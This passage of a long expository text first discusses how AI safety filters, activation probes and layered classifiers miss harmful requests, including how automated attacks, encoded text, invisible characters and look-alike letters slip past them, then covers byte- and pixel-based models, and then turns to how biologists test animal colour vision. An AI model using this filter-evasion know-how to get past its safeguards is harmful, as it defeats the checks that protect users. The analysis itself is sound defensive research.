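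Saving only the output is also not enough. Some training systems replace re-tokenized text with the IDs that the model originally wrote, but He and colleagues object that this falsifies the later prompt. In their example, the model wrote h|aving but then read hav|ing, so an accurate log needs both splits. The log should identify the tokenizer version, because the IDs mean nothing without it. Logging helps with investigations and training, but it doesn't stop a harmful request from reaching the model.

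Cleaning the text once, before either program tokenizes it, ensures that the filter and the model receive the same characters, although two different tokenizers will still split them differently. This removes differences caused by any invisible characters and look-alikes that the normalization covers. If the developer cleans only the filter's copy, the model acts on characters that the filter never received. However, cleaning both copies can affect the model's answers. *TokDrift* (2025) reports that even changes to spacing or variable names can substantially alter the output of models for writing code.

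A shared tokenizer removes that difference. Alibaba's Qwen team built its filter on its own Qwen3 models, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that classifies each token as the model generates it. This version was only modestly less accurate than the one that reads complete responses. Sharing a tokenizer helps most if the filter receives the model's actual token IDs. A filter that receives text and tokenizes it again will split "lower" into low|er even when the model's own tokens were lo|w|er.

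A filter that uses the same tokenizer as its model also inherits the tokenizer's weaknesses, such as poor splits in some languages. Alqahtani and colleagues recommend that developers compare vocabularies and token lengths before they reuse a tokenizer. The same comparison would show how much a filter's tokenizer differs from its model's.

### Reading the model's activations

A probe on the model's activations avoids the mismatch because it has no tokenizer of its own. *PGuard* (2026) describes probes that run inside the software that runs the model. They can pass suspicious conversations to a separate filter, as Anthropic's probe can. To save time, they can score only one token in every few.

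But a probe can do well on ordinary prompts and still fail under attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested one on Vicuna 7B, a weakly protected model from 2023. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 percent of harmful prompts in their original form. After an automated attack added ordinary-sounding sentences to the prompts, the probe blocked none of them, while a separate filter with 8 billion parameters blocked 96 percent. A similar probe on Llama 2 still blocked 49 percent, so developers have to test a probe again for each model.

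Probes can also flag a harmless request because its topic is dangerous. For example, a security researcher may need to examine harmful instructions to test a filter. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that probes that separated broad sets of harmful and harmless requests well could still block legitimate work on a dangerous topic or miss harmful requests.

### Two filters that each miss 10 percent

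A developer can also use several filters and block a request if any of them flags it. The benefit depends on whether they miss the same requests. If two filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful requests, the share that both miss is

P = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each filter misses 10 percent, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The table also shows the false alarms if each filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests and these errors have the same correlation.

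| Correlation | Harmful requests that both miss | Harmless requests that at least one blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 1% | 1.99% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 (errors coincide) | 10% | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second filter stops fewer than half of the harmful requests that the first one misses. It would stop nine in ten if their errors were independent. If the two filters never missed the same request, the correlation would be about −0.11 and no harmful request would get past both. Different filters also produce more false alarms in total, because each adds its own.

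The formula applies only when both filters receive the same request, and attackers can adapt to the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards for Vicuna separately, then attacked combinations of them. The separate results implied that 47 percent of attacks would succeed against six of the safeguards together, without the large filter. The actual rate was 57 percent, compared with 65 percent against the best of the six alone. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member.

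The large filter alone reduced successful attacks to 3 percent, and adding the other six lowered that only to about 2 percent. All seven filters refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with eight for the unprotected model. These rates come from old models and should not be applied to current products, but they show that extra filters can add many false alarms for little extra protection.

Two safeguards can also be highly correlated because neither blocks anything. This was true of two of the safeguards on 800 shared prompts, where their correlation was exactly 1. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the unprotected model on the same prompts for comparison.

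### When a shared blind spot helps

A blind spot that a model shares with its filter does little harm, because the model can't usefully answer a request it can't read. The filter only has to read whatever the model can read. Giving the filter the model's token IDs or activations helps, but a small filter may still fail to decode Base64 that a larger model with the same vocabulary reads easily.

Two filters protect a model better if their blind spots differ, because each can catch harmful requests that the other misses. This is a good reason to pair a probe with a separate text filter. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that such combinations consistently beat probes alone, and a combination also did better in Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers.

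Choosing filters with different tokenizers is a less certain way to get different blind spots. In Leong's tests, sharing a type of architecture explained only 1.1 percent of the variation in how much two classifiers disagreed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, so two strong filters from different companies may still miss the same requests.

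Combining filters with different blind spots also protects less against an attacker who has access to both. When Leong attacked two related classifiers at once, the attack fooled both on 6 of the 13 prompts they had both originally flagged.

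## Models that read bytes or images instead of word pieces

If a tokenizer causes a blind spot, a model without a tokenizer should not have it. Researchers have built many such models, some reading text as bytes and others as images, and compared them with ordinary models that have a similar size or use similar compute.

### ByT5 and the cost of long sequences

ByT5 (Xue et al., 2022) reads UTF-8 bytes directly, so its vocabulary is little more than the 256 byte values. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) cites ByT5's finding that byte models cope better with noise and unusual spellings. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) adds that these models learn well from limited data but take longer to train and need much more compute to run.

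The extra computation comes from longer sequences. The average Llama 3 token covers about four characters of English, so a plain byte model needs about four times as many steps for the same text.

The developer of a byte model must therefore make it smaller or pay for more computation. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) compared two Llama-style models that used the same data and the same computation per byte. The model with a tokenizer had 760 million parameters and averaged 53.3 percent on seven standard benchmarks. The plain byte model could have only 210 million parameters and averaged 44.1 percent.

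### Grouping bytes by how predictable they are

Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, or BLT, reads every byte but runs its largest part less often. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, first use a small byte model to estimate how uncertain the next byte is. They measure this as entropy:

H = − Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that the small model gives to byte v. If eight bytes are equally likely, H is 3 bits. If one byte has a probability of 95 percent and another has 5 percent, H is about 0.29 bits. A new group of bytes, called a patch, starts wherever H exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1 bit, only the first case would start a new patch.

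Pagnoni and colleagues use the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?" as an example. The first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but after "M" the rest of "Mozart" is easy, so the name can form a single patch. A small encoder turns each patch into one list of numbers, the large transformer runs once per patch, and a small decoder writes the next bytes. The decoder also receives the encoder's results for individual bytes, so it still has access to the letters.

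The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter BLT and a model with Llama 3's tokenizer on the same data with the same amount of computation. BLT averaged 61.1 percent on seven standard benchmarks and the Llama model 60.0 percent. When they added noise such as missing letters or random capitals to one benchmark, BLT scored 64.3 percent and the Llama model 56.9 percent.

The two models differed most on CUTE, a benchmark about the makeup of words:

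| Task | Llama 3 tokenizer | BLT |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| Say whether a word contains a letter | 0.0% | 55.9% |
| Replace a letter | 0.4% | 48.7% |
| Swap two letters | 2.6% | 11.5% |
| Delete a letter | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| Insert a letter | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Delete a word from a sentence | 75.5% | 56.1% |

Some of the Llama scores are suspiciously low. Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so a model that scores zero is probably not answering in the expected form. In Hiraoka and Inui's tests, Meta's own Llama 3 8B, which has the same tokenizer, spelled 94 percent of single tokens correctly. The table therefore probably exaggerates how much BLT gained.

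BLT spelled almost every word correctly but inserted a letter correctly only 7.6 percent of the time, hardly better than the Llama model. As in the letter-counting experiments, a model with access to the letters still has to learn how to use them.

### Boundaries that the model learns

BLT depends on a separate model to place its boundaries. H-Net, the design that Hwang and colleagues introduced, learns them together with everything else. Its encoder produces a list of numbers for each byte, and a "routing module" compares each list with the one before it:

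p = ½ · (1 − cos(q, k))

Here q is computed from the current byte and k from the previous one, each by a learned transformation. The cosine is 1 when q and k point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A chunk starts when p is at least 0.5. A cosine of 0.8 gives p = 0.1 and no boundary, while −0.4 gives p = 0.7 and a boundary. Only the bytes at boundaries go on to the large main network.

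Such yes-or-no choices are hard to train because a small change in p usually changes nothing. H-Net therefore blends the result for an uncertain chunk with the results before it, in proportion to p. The model's error then varies smoothly with p, so training can adjust the boundaries. An extra term in the training objective keeps the chunks near a target length.

The learned chunks are much like tokens. H-Net mostly puts boundaries at spaces, and its chunks average 4.8 bytes, compared with 4.6 for GPT-2's tokens. A version with a second round of grouping also joins words into phrases, including "such as".

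Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, found traces of the same structure in a transformer with no built-in grouping. When it copied words written without spaces, its middle layers concentrated on positions near the ends of the words. When the researchers restricted seven of its 28 layers to averages of local groups of bytes, its scores hardly fell. Models apparently benefit from grouping text into larger units even if no tokenizer groups it.

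With data and computation matched, the two-round H-Net averaged 58.2 percent on the standard benchmarks, against 55.5 percent for a model with GPT-2's tokenizer. On noisy versions of a benchmark where guessing scores 25 percent, H-Net averaged 40.9 percent and the tokenized model 32.3 percent. Much of that gap came from text in capitals, on which H-Net scored 61.7 percent and the tokenized model 43.0 percent. But when the capital letters were separated by spaces, neither model scored above 32 percent.

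Training on noisy text can help models read words with spaces between the letters, especially byte models. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) describes models based on Llama 3.2 3B that were trained further on noisy text. On text with spaces between the characters, the byte model improved from 48.8 to 56.1 percent, while the subword model stayed at about 46.6 percent.

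### Converting a finished model

Developers keep improving the data and training methods for subword models, and a byte model trained from scratch has to match those improvements. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) instead converted Olmo 3 7B, a finished subword model from the Allen Institute for AI, into a byte model using less than 1 percent of a typical training budget.

Bolmo keeps the original model's large transformer but replaces the input and output parts with small networks that read and write bytes. In the first stage of training, the researchers froze the transformer and trained the new parts to reproduce the original model's behaviour, including its token boundaries. A tokenizer uses later characters to decide where a token ends. For example, it may make " Wor" a token in " Wor!" but not in " World!". Bolmo's boundary predictor therefore looks one byte ahead when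 it reads a prompt, and quickly learned to match the tokenizer more than 99 percent of the time. In the second stage, the researchers trained the whole model so it could learn to use the bytes.

| Kind of task | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in words | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Maths | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 |
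| Answering in free text | 72.4 | 70.9 |

Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the losses to the additional training, not to reading bytes. The training also explains part of the gain on characters, because it included 75 million tokens of exercises similar to CUTE. In their tests, three earlier byte models, including BLT, scored between 50.8 and 54.2 percent on CUTE, below the 56.9 percent of the subword Olmo 3. But Bolmo did better on characters than a version of Olmo 3 given the same additional training, so reading bytes made some difference.

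Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for the original. It can be faster than the original with larger patches of about 6.6 bytes, but its scores then fall somewhat.

### Comparing models at equal cost

Whether byte models seem better than subword models depends on what researchers hold equal. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds with up to 3 billion parameters. Byte models predicted text better at the same number of parameters, but subword models predicted it better at the same training compute. When the researchers ran the subword models' layers four times, most of the byte models' lead disappeared, so it seems to come mainly from the extra computation that longer byte sequences require.

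The difference on CUTE was much larger. At 3 billion parameters, the byte model scored 99.9 percent and the subword model 80.8 percent. But even the 200-million-parameter byte model scored 99.2 percent, far above BLT's score, so this version of the test must have been easier. The byte models also had two training aids that the subword models lacked.

These researchers measured prediction in bits per byte, the usual way to compare models that split text differently. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this measure is not neutral. An untrained model that gives every vocabulary entry the same probability scores

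bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) · log₂ V

where V is the vocabulary size. For a byte model this is 1 · log₂ 256, or 8. With Llama 3's vocabulary and 4.4 bytes per token it is 17 / 4.4, or about 3.9. Lower is better, so the tokenized model is far ahead before either has learned anything. Among 85 trained models with different tokenizers, the correlation between bits per byte and task scores ranged only from −0.30 to 0.02. Benchmark scores are therefore better evidence of which model is more useful.

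Models that read bytes can be less accurate on code than subword models but more robust to changes in the problems. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter byte model solved 26.2 percent of programming problems, while a subword model solved 32.9 percent. When the problems were changed, for example by altering the spacing, the byte model scored 18.7 percent and the subword model 14.9 percent. A model trained mostly on tokenized text and partly on raw bytes scored 32.9 percent on the original problems and 19.1 percent on the changed ones.

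The largest published byte model seems to be a 70-billion-parameter conversion of Llama 3.1, which the German company Aleph Alpha describes in *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026). An encoder combines the bytes of each word into one embedding for the Llama transformer. The company trained the converted model on about 118 billion words, roughly 1 percent as much text as Llama 3.1's original training data. It reports better results than Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks in English and German, but did not optimize the model for code or maths. The company also says the design needs 40 percent less computation in German than a baseline, though speed depends on the software and hardware.

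In December 2025, Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that all leading language models still used subword tokens. No leading laboratory seems to have announced a switch since then.

### What happens to each blind spot

Byte models largely avoid glitch tokens. A byte model has no entry for " SolidGoldMagikarp", only for its letters, all of which are common. Some of the 256 byte values remain under-trained, including 13 that never occur in valid UTF-8, but a developer can easily check such a short list. Bolmo is a partial exception. To save computation, it keeps Olmo's table of subword embeddings and adds the embedding of the longest matching subword to each byte's embedding, so a badly trained row could still influence it.

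Reading bytes also prevents unusual splits of the same text in the input, because a string of characters has only one valid UTF-8 sequence. A filter and a model that both read bytes therefore receive the same bytes for the same text, and an investigator can recover them from a text log. The filter and the model may still group the bytes differently. In BLT, the grouping depends on context, so the same word can be grouped into different patches in different sentences.

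Reading bytes still treats languages unequally, because UTF-8 uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Gujarati one. BLT nevertheless translated Gujarati and Bengali into English better than the Llama model did, scoring 5.8 against 2.0 for Gujarati and 12.7 against 4.7 for Bengali. It did worse than the Llama model from English into Thai and Vietnamese.

Invisible characters still reach the model. A byte model may recognise a word containing a zero-width space more easily than a subword model would, because the bytes for the letters are unchanged, but it can also read instructions hidden in invisible characters. Unicode tag characters all begin with the byte 243, which is rare in ordinary text, so a model may have learned little about that byte.

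Encoded requests also remain a problem, because safety training may still not cover them, and reading bytes could make this worse. A Caesar cipher always replaces a given letter's byte with the same other byte, a pattern that a byte model might learn more easily than a subword model. The byte model could then answer more of these requests.

### Reading text as a picture

A model can also receive text as an image, which it divides into small squares called visual patches. PIXEL, an early model of this kind, needs no list of word pieces. *Pixels for Programs?* (2026) reports that PIXEL transferred well between scripts and was robust, but differed in quality from token-based models.

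Chinese suits this approach because the shapes of its characters carry information that token IDs lack. *One Image, No Tokens* (2026) compared two models that differed only in whether they received Chinese text as token embeddings or as one image. The image model learned faster, reached higher accuracy and handled corrupted input better. It still predicted its output as tokens, so this design replaces the tokenizer only for input.

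A model that can see the letters in a word may still fail to rearrange them. *See the Text* (2025) tested 3-billion-parameter models on unscrambling words. The ordinary text model solved 10.94 percent of 3,200 puzzles, and a version trained to read text as images solved 12.50 percent, about 50 more puzzles.

Images can also save computation. Li, Lan and Zhou (2025), in *Text or Pixels?*, turned long texts into single images and often nearly halved the number of tokens the language model had to process, without reducing performance on two benchmarks. Packing more text into each visual token makes it harder to read. *Pixels for Programs?* cites a system that read English pages with about 97 percent precision when each visual token replaced fewer than ten text tokens, but only about 60 percent when each replaced about 20. An image model may misread a digit of an account number in small print,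 while a subword model receives every character, even if it handles them badly.

A model that reads text as an image also has much the same blind spot for disguised words as a human reader. A zero-width space leaves no mark in the image, and a Cyrillic о looks like a Latin one in most fonts. This protects the model from invisible instructions, but it could approve a web address in which a Cyrillic letter replaces a Latin one, which other software would treat as a different address from the original.

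### Small changes to pixels

Some models also turn images into tokens from a fixed list. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, tested how stable these tokens are. An encoder first converts an image into a series of lists of numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on. The tokenizer then replaces each one with the nearest entry in a learned "codebook":

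token i = the k that minimizes ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖

Suppose a codebook has two entries, at 0 and 10. A value of 4.9 becomes the first token and 5.1 becomes the second, so a tiny change near the midpoint can change the token.

The researchers made small changes to photographs, some meant to shift the encoder's numbers as far as possible and others aimed at the final answer. No pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, changed by more than 2 or 4. They then retrained the encoder of the UniTok tokenizer to give similar numbers for the original and altered images. The table shows UniTok's average accuracy at recognising objects in three sets of images when the changes were aimed at the final answer.

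| Largest change used in retraining | Original images | Changes up to 2 | Changes up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 82.4% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| 8 | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| 16 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 49.3% |

Retraining with changes of up to 8 restored much of the accuracy on altered images but lowered accuracy on normal ones by about six percentage points. Retraining with changes of up to 16 reduced accuracy on normal images much further, and accuracy on altered images was also lower than with changes of up to 8. The improvement carried over to a language model that answers questions about images. With the original encoder, changes of up to 2 reduced that model's accuracy from 66.9 to 10.0 percent. With the retrained encoder and no other modification, it scored 59.1 percent on normal images and 47.1 percent on altered ones.

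Switched tokens only partly explain why the attacks work. With another tokenizer, TiTok, even attacks that failed to change the answer altered about 125 of an image's 128 tokens. Image encoders without a codebook have a similar weakness, so removing the tokens would not be enough to fix it. The tests used photographs, and pages of text might give different results.

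## How biologists find out what another animal can sense

Sensory ecology studies how organisms get information from their surroundings and what they use it for. One of its central ideas comes from Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), a Baltic German biologist who argued that each kind of animal lives in its own world, made up of what it can perceive and what it can do. He called this world the animal's Umwelt, the ordinary German word for environment.

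### The tick's world

Von Uexküll (1934) used the tick to explain the idea in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*. An older translation of the same book, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, describes how the female finds a host. After mating, she climbs a twig. She has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her upwards. She waits until she smells butyric acid, which comes from the skin glands of mammals, and then drops. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot and starts to feed, but if it is cold, she has missed and has to climb again.

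Uexküll compared the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. He recorded only that she acts on butyric acid, without asking what it smells like to her, and he thought the first task in studying an Umwelt was to find such cues. Biologists still work within this limit, because an experiment can show what an animal responds to but not what the experience is like.

His evidence about the tick was thin. He credits his account of its life to "recent publications" and describes only one kind of experiment, in which ticks pierced an artificial membrane and drank any liquid of the right temperature. He concluded that ticks have no sense of taste, but the experiment doesn't show this, because an animal might taste a difference and drink anyway.

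He also wrote that the tick picks out only butyric acid from her surroundings, an exaggeration even by his own account, in which she also uses warmth and light. Donzé, McMahon and Guerin later reported in *Rumen metabolites serve ticks to exploit large mammals* that adults of every hard tick species they tested were attracted to cud, the half-digested food that cattle bring back up to chew. The ticks had smell receptors for three classes of chemicals in it: carboxylic acids (which include butyric acid), phenols and indoles. Chemicals from any one class were enough to attract them.

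Ticks also respond to carbon dioxide, which mammals breathe out. According to *The black-legged tick Ixodes scapularis detects CO2 without the Haller's organ* (2024), the gas seems to make ticks active without drawing them towards its source. Ticks still responded after researchers disabled or amputated the Haller's organ, a sense organ on the front legs, so they must detect the gas with some other structure, which biologists had not identified as of 2024.

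As part of his wider theory, Uexküll rejected Darwinism and believed that every living thing has its proper place in a natural plan. *Uexküll's Surroundings* (Schnödl and Sprenger, 2021) documents his work for a Nazi committee on legal philosophy and argues that his biology can't be separated from his antidemocratic politics. The narrower claim that animals differ in what they can detect doesn't depend on such a plan. Biologists can test it directly, and it has held up well. *Perception Space* (Chittka and Brockmann, 2005) describes abilities that people lack, such as the magnetic compass of birds, the electric sense of some fish and bees' ultraviolet vision.

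### Judging animals by human senses

Biologists now expect some animals to sense things that people can't. Caves, Nowicki and Johnsen (2019), in *Von Uexküll Revisited*, warn that they are worse at recognizing the opposite case, in which people notice something that the animal does not. The authors describe three ways in which human perception can mislead a researcher:

1. Assuming, without a test, that an animal perceives a stimulus the way people perceive or measure it.
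2. Giving a stimulus too much importance because it looks complex or striking to a person.
3. Assuming that animals divide up the sensory world in the same way as scientists.

Bullfighting is an example of the first. People once thought that the cape's red colour provoked the bull, but *Through an animal's eye* points out that bulls don't perceive red. The second can happen with fine markings, because humans see more sharply than most animals, and a detailed pattern may be a blur to the animal it is supposed to impress. *How our perceptual and cognitive biases may influence our study* gives hue and brightness as an example of the third. Scientists treat these as separate properties of a colour, but an animal's visual system may not separate them.

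Caves and colleagues recommend combining studies of the sense organs with tests of behaviour. Research on honeybees shows why biologists need both.

### A coloured card among grey ones

By the early twentieth century, several naturalists had trained bees to visit coloured cards for food, but this did not prove that bees see colour. A blue card is usually darker or lighter than a yellow one, so a colour-blind bee could learn to tell the cards apart by brightness, as a person can in a black-and-white photograph.

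In 1914, the Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch published a test that ruled this out. He trained bees to find sugar water on a card of one colour, then removed the sugar water and put the card among grey ones, at first in 30 shades and later in 15. A colour-blind bee would see the coloured card as a shade of grey, so it should confuse it with at least one of the others. Bees trained on blue still went to the blue card. Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel (2014), in *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee*, note that the ant researcher Auguste Forel had proposed the method a few years earlier, and that biologists have since used it on many other species.

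The test works only if the greys are close enough in brightness. If von Frisch had used just a black card and a white one, a colour-blind bee could have found the blue card by choosing the one of medium brightness.

Von Frisch tried 16 colours, from violet to red and purple, and found that bees confused red with black. Earlier, in 1910, the American zoologist Charles Henry Turner had trained bees to visit red cardboard baited with honey. They preferred it to blue and green cardboard without honey, and some writers credit Turner with the first proof of colour vision in bees. Giurfa and colleagues (2021), in *Charles Henry Turner and the cognitive behavior of bees*, admire his work but disagree, because he did not control for brightness, his red probably looked colourless to the bees, and smell influenced their choices in most of his experiments.

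Von Frisch's proof also has critics. *How Bees Discriminate a Pattern of Two Colours from Its Mirror Image* cites early experiments by Hess, who put the patterns behind glass to keep out odours. His bees, trained on yellow, could not tell it from other colours.

Later experiments with coloured lights answer this objection well, since lights have no smell. Daumer showed bees a mixture of two lights that people would see as blue and yellow, and found a single intermediate colour that the bees could not tell from the mixture. Because the two stimuli were physically different, the bees' confusion shows which differences their visual system discards. From a series of such matches, Daumer concluded that bees have three primary colours, whereas a colour-blind animal would have only one.

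### What the receptors let in

A behavioural test shows whether an animal can use a difference, but if it can't, the test doesn't show where the difference is lost. To find out what the eye registers, physiologists insert a fine electrode into a single receptor cell and record its response to light of different wavelengths. In honeybees they found three types of receptor, which respond most strongly at 344 nanometres (ultraviolet), 436 nanometres (blue) and 544 nanometres (green). These agree with Daumer's three primaries, and the lack of a red receptor explains why bees confused red with black.

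An animal can't see light that none of its receptors absorb, but the receptors don't determine how it uses the light they do absorb. Some species have receptor types that play no part in colour vision, and bees don't always use all three of their types. When a target takes up only a small part of a bee's field of view, the bee detects it with its green receptors alone and can't see its colour. Recordings from the receptors would not show this, because the cells work the same way for large and small targets. Researchers discovered it by varying target size in behavioural tests.

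### How small a difference can the animal detect?

Once biologists know that an animal sees colour, they can measure how finely it distinguishes colours. They train it to choose one colour, offer that colour beside a similar one, and reduce the difference until the animal can no longer choose reliably. The smallest difference it can still detect is its threshold.

Von Helversen did this with individual bees and lights that each had a single wavelength. The bees did best at around 400 and 500 nanometres, where they could distinguish two lights only 4.5 nanometres apart. These wavelengths lie between the peaks of neighbouring receptor types, where a small step in wavelength makes one receptor respond more and its neighbour less, so the balance between them changes quickly. Near a receptor's peak, the same step hardly changes its response.

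The 4.5-nanometre threshold is the point at which bees chose correctly 70 percent of the time. A researcher who required 90 percent would report a larger threshold for the same bees.

The threshold also depends on how the animal makes decisions. Nerve signals vary at random, so two identical lights will sometimes seem different. A bee that reacts to the slightest apparent difference will often react to identical lights, but if it waits for a larger difference, it will miss some real ones. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues use the term "response criterion" for how large a difference must seem before the bee reacts. The criterion can shift with the animal's motivation, its training and the consequences of a mistake, so a bee may do worse on one day than another even though its eyes have not changed.

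Animals can also pass a test by using a cue the researcher did not intend. In some tests of colour vision, experimenters punish bees' wrong choices with bitter quinine. The bees may then use any information that helps them avoid it, including small differences in brightness, so the test may not measure colour vision alone.

### Twelve receptor types and poor discrimination

Most animals with colour vision have two to four types of colour receptor. Some mantis shrimps, which are crustaceans, have twelve, covering wavelengths from about 300 to 720 nanometres. One might expect from their receptors alone that they distinguish colours better than any other animal.

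In *A different form of color vision in Mantis Shrimp*, Thoen, How and colleagues (2014) tested how well mantis shrimp tell similar colours apart and found that they do it poorly. According to Popular Science's *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You've Been Told*, the researchers trained between four and seven animals of a small species, *Haptosquilla trispinosa*, to recognize ten colours, then checked whether the animals could distinguish those colours from similar ones. In *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, Wang and Marshall (2025) compare the result with those for other animals, though the ranges compared cover different parts of the spectrum.

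| Animal | Smallest difference it can detect |
|---|---|
| Butterfly | less than 1 to 15 nm |
| Human | 1 to 8 nm |
| Goldfish | 3 to 20 nm |
| Honeybee | 5 to 20 nm |
| Mantis shrimp | 15 to 25 nm |

According to Live Science's *In Photos*, pure yellow and orange differ by about 25 nanometres in wavelength. A person with three types of colour receptor can therefore see many distinctions that a mantis shrimp with twelve cannot.

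The reason must lie in how the animal processes the signals. In bees and people, nerve cells subtract the signal of one receptor type from that of another, which biologists call opponent processing. This subtraction makes small differences in wavelength detectable even when each receptor responds to a wide range. Thoen and colleagues argued that their results rule out opponent processing in mantis shrimps. They proposed that the animal scans an object and identifies its colour from the pattern of receptors that respond, which would allow it to recognize colours but not to tell similar ones apart.

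Later experiments support the measurements more than the explanation. If a mantis shrimp used only the pattern of active receptors, it should confuse pale colours with grey, because the two produce similar patterns. Streets, England and Marshall (2022), in *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*, tested the same species with pale and strong versions of red, orange, green and blue. The animals could tell all eight from grey and tended to do better with the pale ones. Their performance fell during captivity under artificial light, possibly because the pigments in their eyes had changed. Laboratory tests may therefore underestimate what wild animals can do.

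Wang and Marshall adapted von Frisch's method. They trained freshly caught mantis shrimps to take food from a small coloured object beside two grey ones, then covered the tank with a filter of the same colour as the food object. Under a green filter, for example, a grey object also reflects mostly green light, so it activates much the same receptors as the green object. To tell the grey and green objects apart, an animal would have to compare the strength of signals from different receptors. With three objects, an animal that guessed would choose correctly 33 percent of the time.

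| Colour of target and filter | Correct in natural light | Correct in coloured light |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 71% | 76% |
| Red | 75% | 74% |
| Blue | 76% | 40% |

The green and red results are good evidence of opponent processing, and Wang and Marshall suggest that mantis shrimps combine it with the pattern method. The failure in blue light is harder to interpret because it comes from only 20 trials with four animals, and the researchers calculated that the blue object contrasted very little with the grey ones under that filter. Nobody has yet explained why mantis shrimps distinguish colours so coarsely when their eyes have so many receptor types.

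### Predicting thresholds from receptor noise

Researchers can't test every animal on every pair of colours, so they also use models to predict which pairs an animal can tell apart. Misha Vorobyev and Daniel Osorio published a widely used model in 1998. Its equations covered animals with two, three or four receptor types, according to Clark, Santer and Brebner (2017), who extend them to any number in *A generalized equation for the calculation of receptor noise limited colour distances*.

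The model treats random variation in the receptors as the limit on discrimination. For two receptor types, the distance between two colours is

ΔS = |Δf₁ − Δf₂| / √(e₁² + e₂²)

Here Δf₁ is the natural logarithm of the first receptor's response to one colour divided by its response to the other, and Δf₂ is the same for the second receptor. The noise in the two receptor types is e₁ and e₂. The top of the fraction is the difference the animal could use, and the bottom is the typical size of the random error in that difference. When ΔS is 1, the two are equal, and this is the model's threshold.

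Suppose the first receptor responds 1.10 times as strongly to one colour as to the other, the second responds 0.95 times as strongly, and the noise is 0.05 in each. The logarithms are 0.095 and −0.051, which differ by 0.147. The combined noise is √0.005, or 0.071, so ΔS is about 2.07 and the animal should be able to tell the colours apart. If the noise were twice as large, ΔS would be 1.04, just above the threshold.

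If both receptors respond 1.10 times as strongly, the logarithms are equal and ΔS is zero, so a change in brightness that affects both receptors equally has no effect in the model. The model predicts discrimination by colour alone, which von Frisch tested with grey cards.

For an animal with three receptor types, such as the bee, the formula compares all three pairs:

ΔS² = [e_S²(Δf_L − Δf_M)² + e_M²(Δf_L − Δf_S)² + e_L²(Δf_S − Δf_M)²] / [(e_S e_M)² + (e_S e_L)² + (e_M e_L)²]

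S, M and L are the receptors for short, medium and long wavelengths, which in bees are ultraviolet, blue and green. *The role of colour patterns for the recognition of flowers by bees* gives their noise values as 0.13, 0.06 and 0.12, based on recordings from single cells. With these values, a colour change that affects only the blue receptor reaches the threshold when that receptor's response rises by about 11 percent. The ultraviolet receptor is noisier, so its response has to rise by about 15 percent.

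The model assumes that the animal compares its receptors' signals through opponent processing, and that later stages add almost no noise and lose no information. The usual version also assumes that noise is a constant proportion of the signal. This is reasonable in bright light, but in dim light the random arrival of photons adds noise and impairs colour vision, as *Thresholds and noise limitations of colour vision in dim light* (2017) explains.

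The predictions are good for honeybees. Some bees do better than the noise in single receptors would allow, but an animal can reduce noise by combining signals from several receptors of the same type. Averaging four, for example, halves the random error. The bees would never have had to combine more receptors than the limit researchers had estimated from separate tests of how small a coloured target bees can detect.

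But a good fit does not prove that receptor noise is the cause. A rival model by Werner Backhaus, in which receptor noise is negligible and the limiting noise arises in the later, opponent stage, also describes many of the bees' choices well. Two findings favour Vorobyev and Osorio's model. Recordings showed that the receptors are much noisier than earlier calculations had assumed. Backhaus's model predicted that bees would do worse when a target contrasted very strongly with its background, but they did not.

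### Where the prediction fails

If the model were correct for every colour, the measured threshold would always be close to 1. *Colour discrimination thresholds vary throughout colour space in a reef fish* tested this in a triggerfish with three receptor types. For strong greens and blues, average thresholds ranged from 1.3 to 5.8. With one set of blues, no fish reached the required success rate even at a ΔS of 4.6. Errors in the researchers' estimates of receptor noise could explain some of the mismatch, but a biologist who relied on a threshold of 1 would have concluded that the fish could see many colour differences that it could not.

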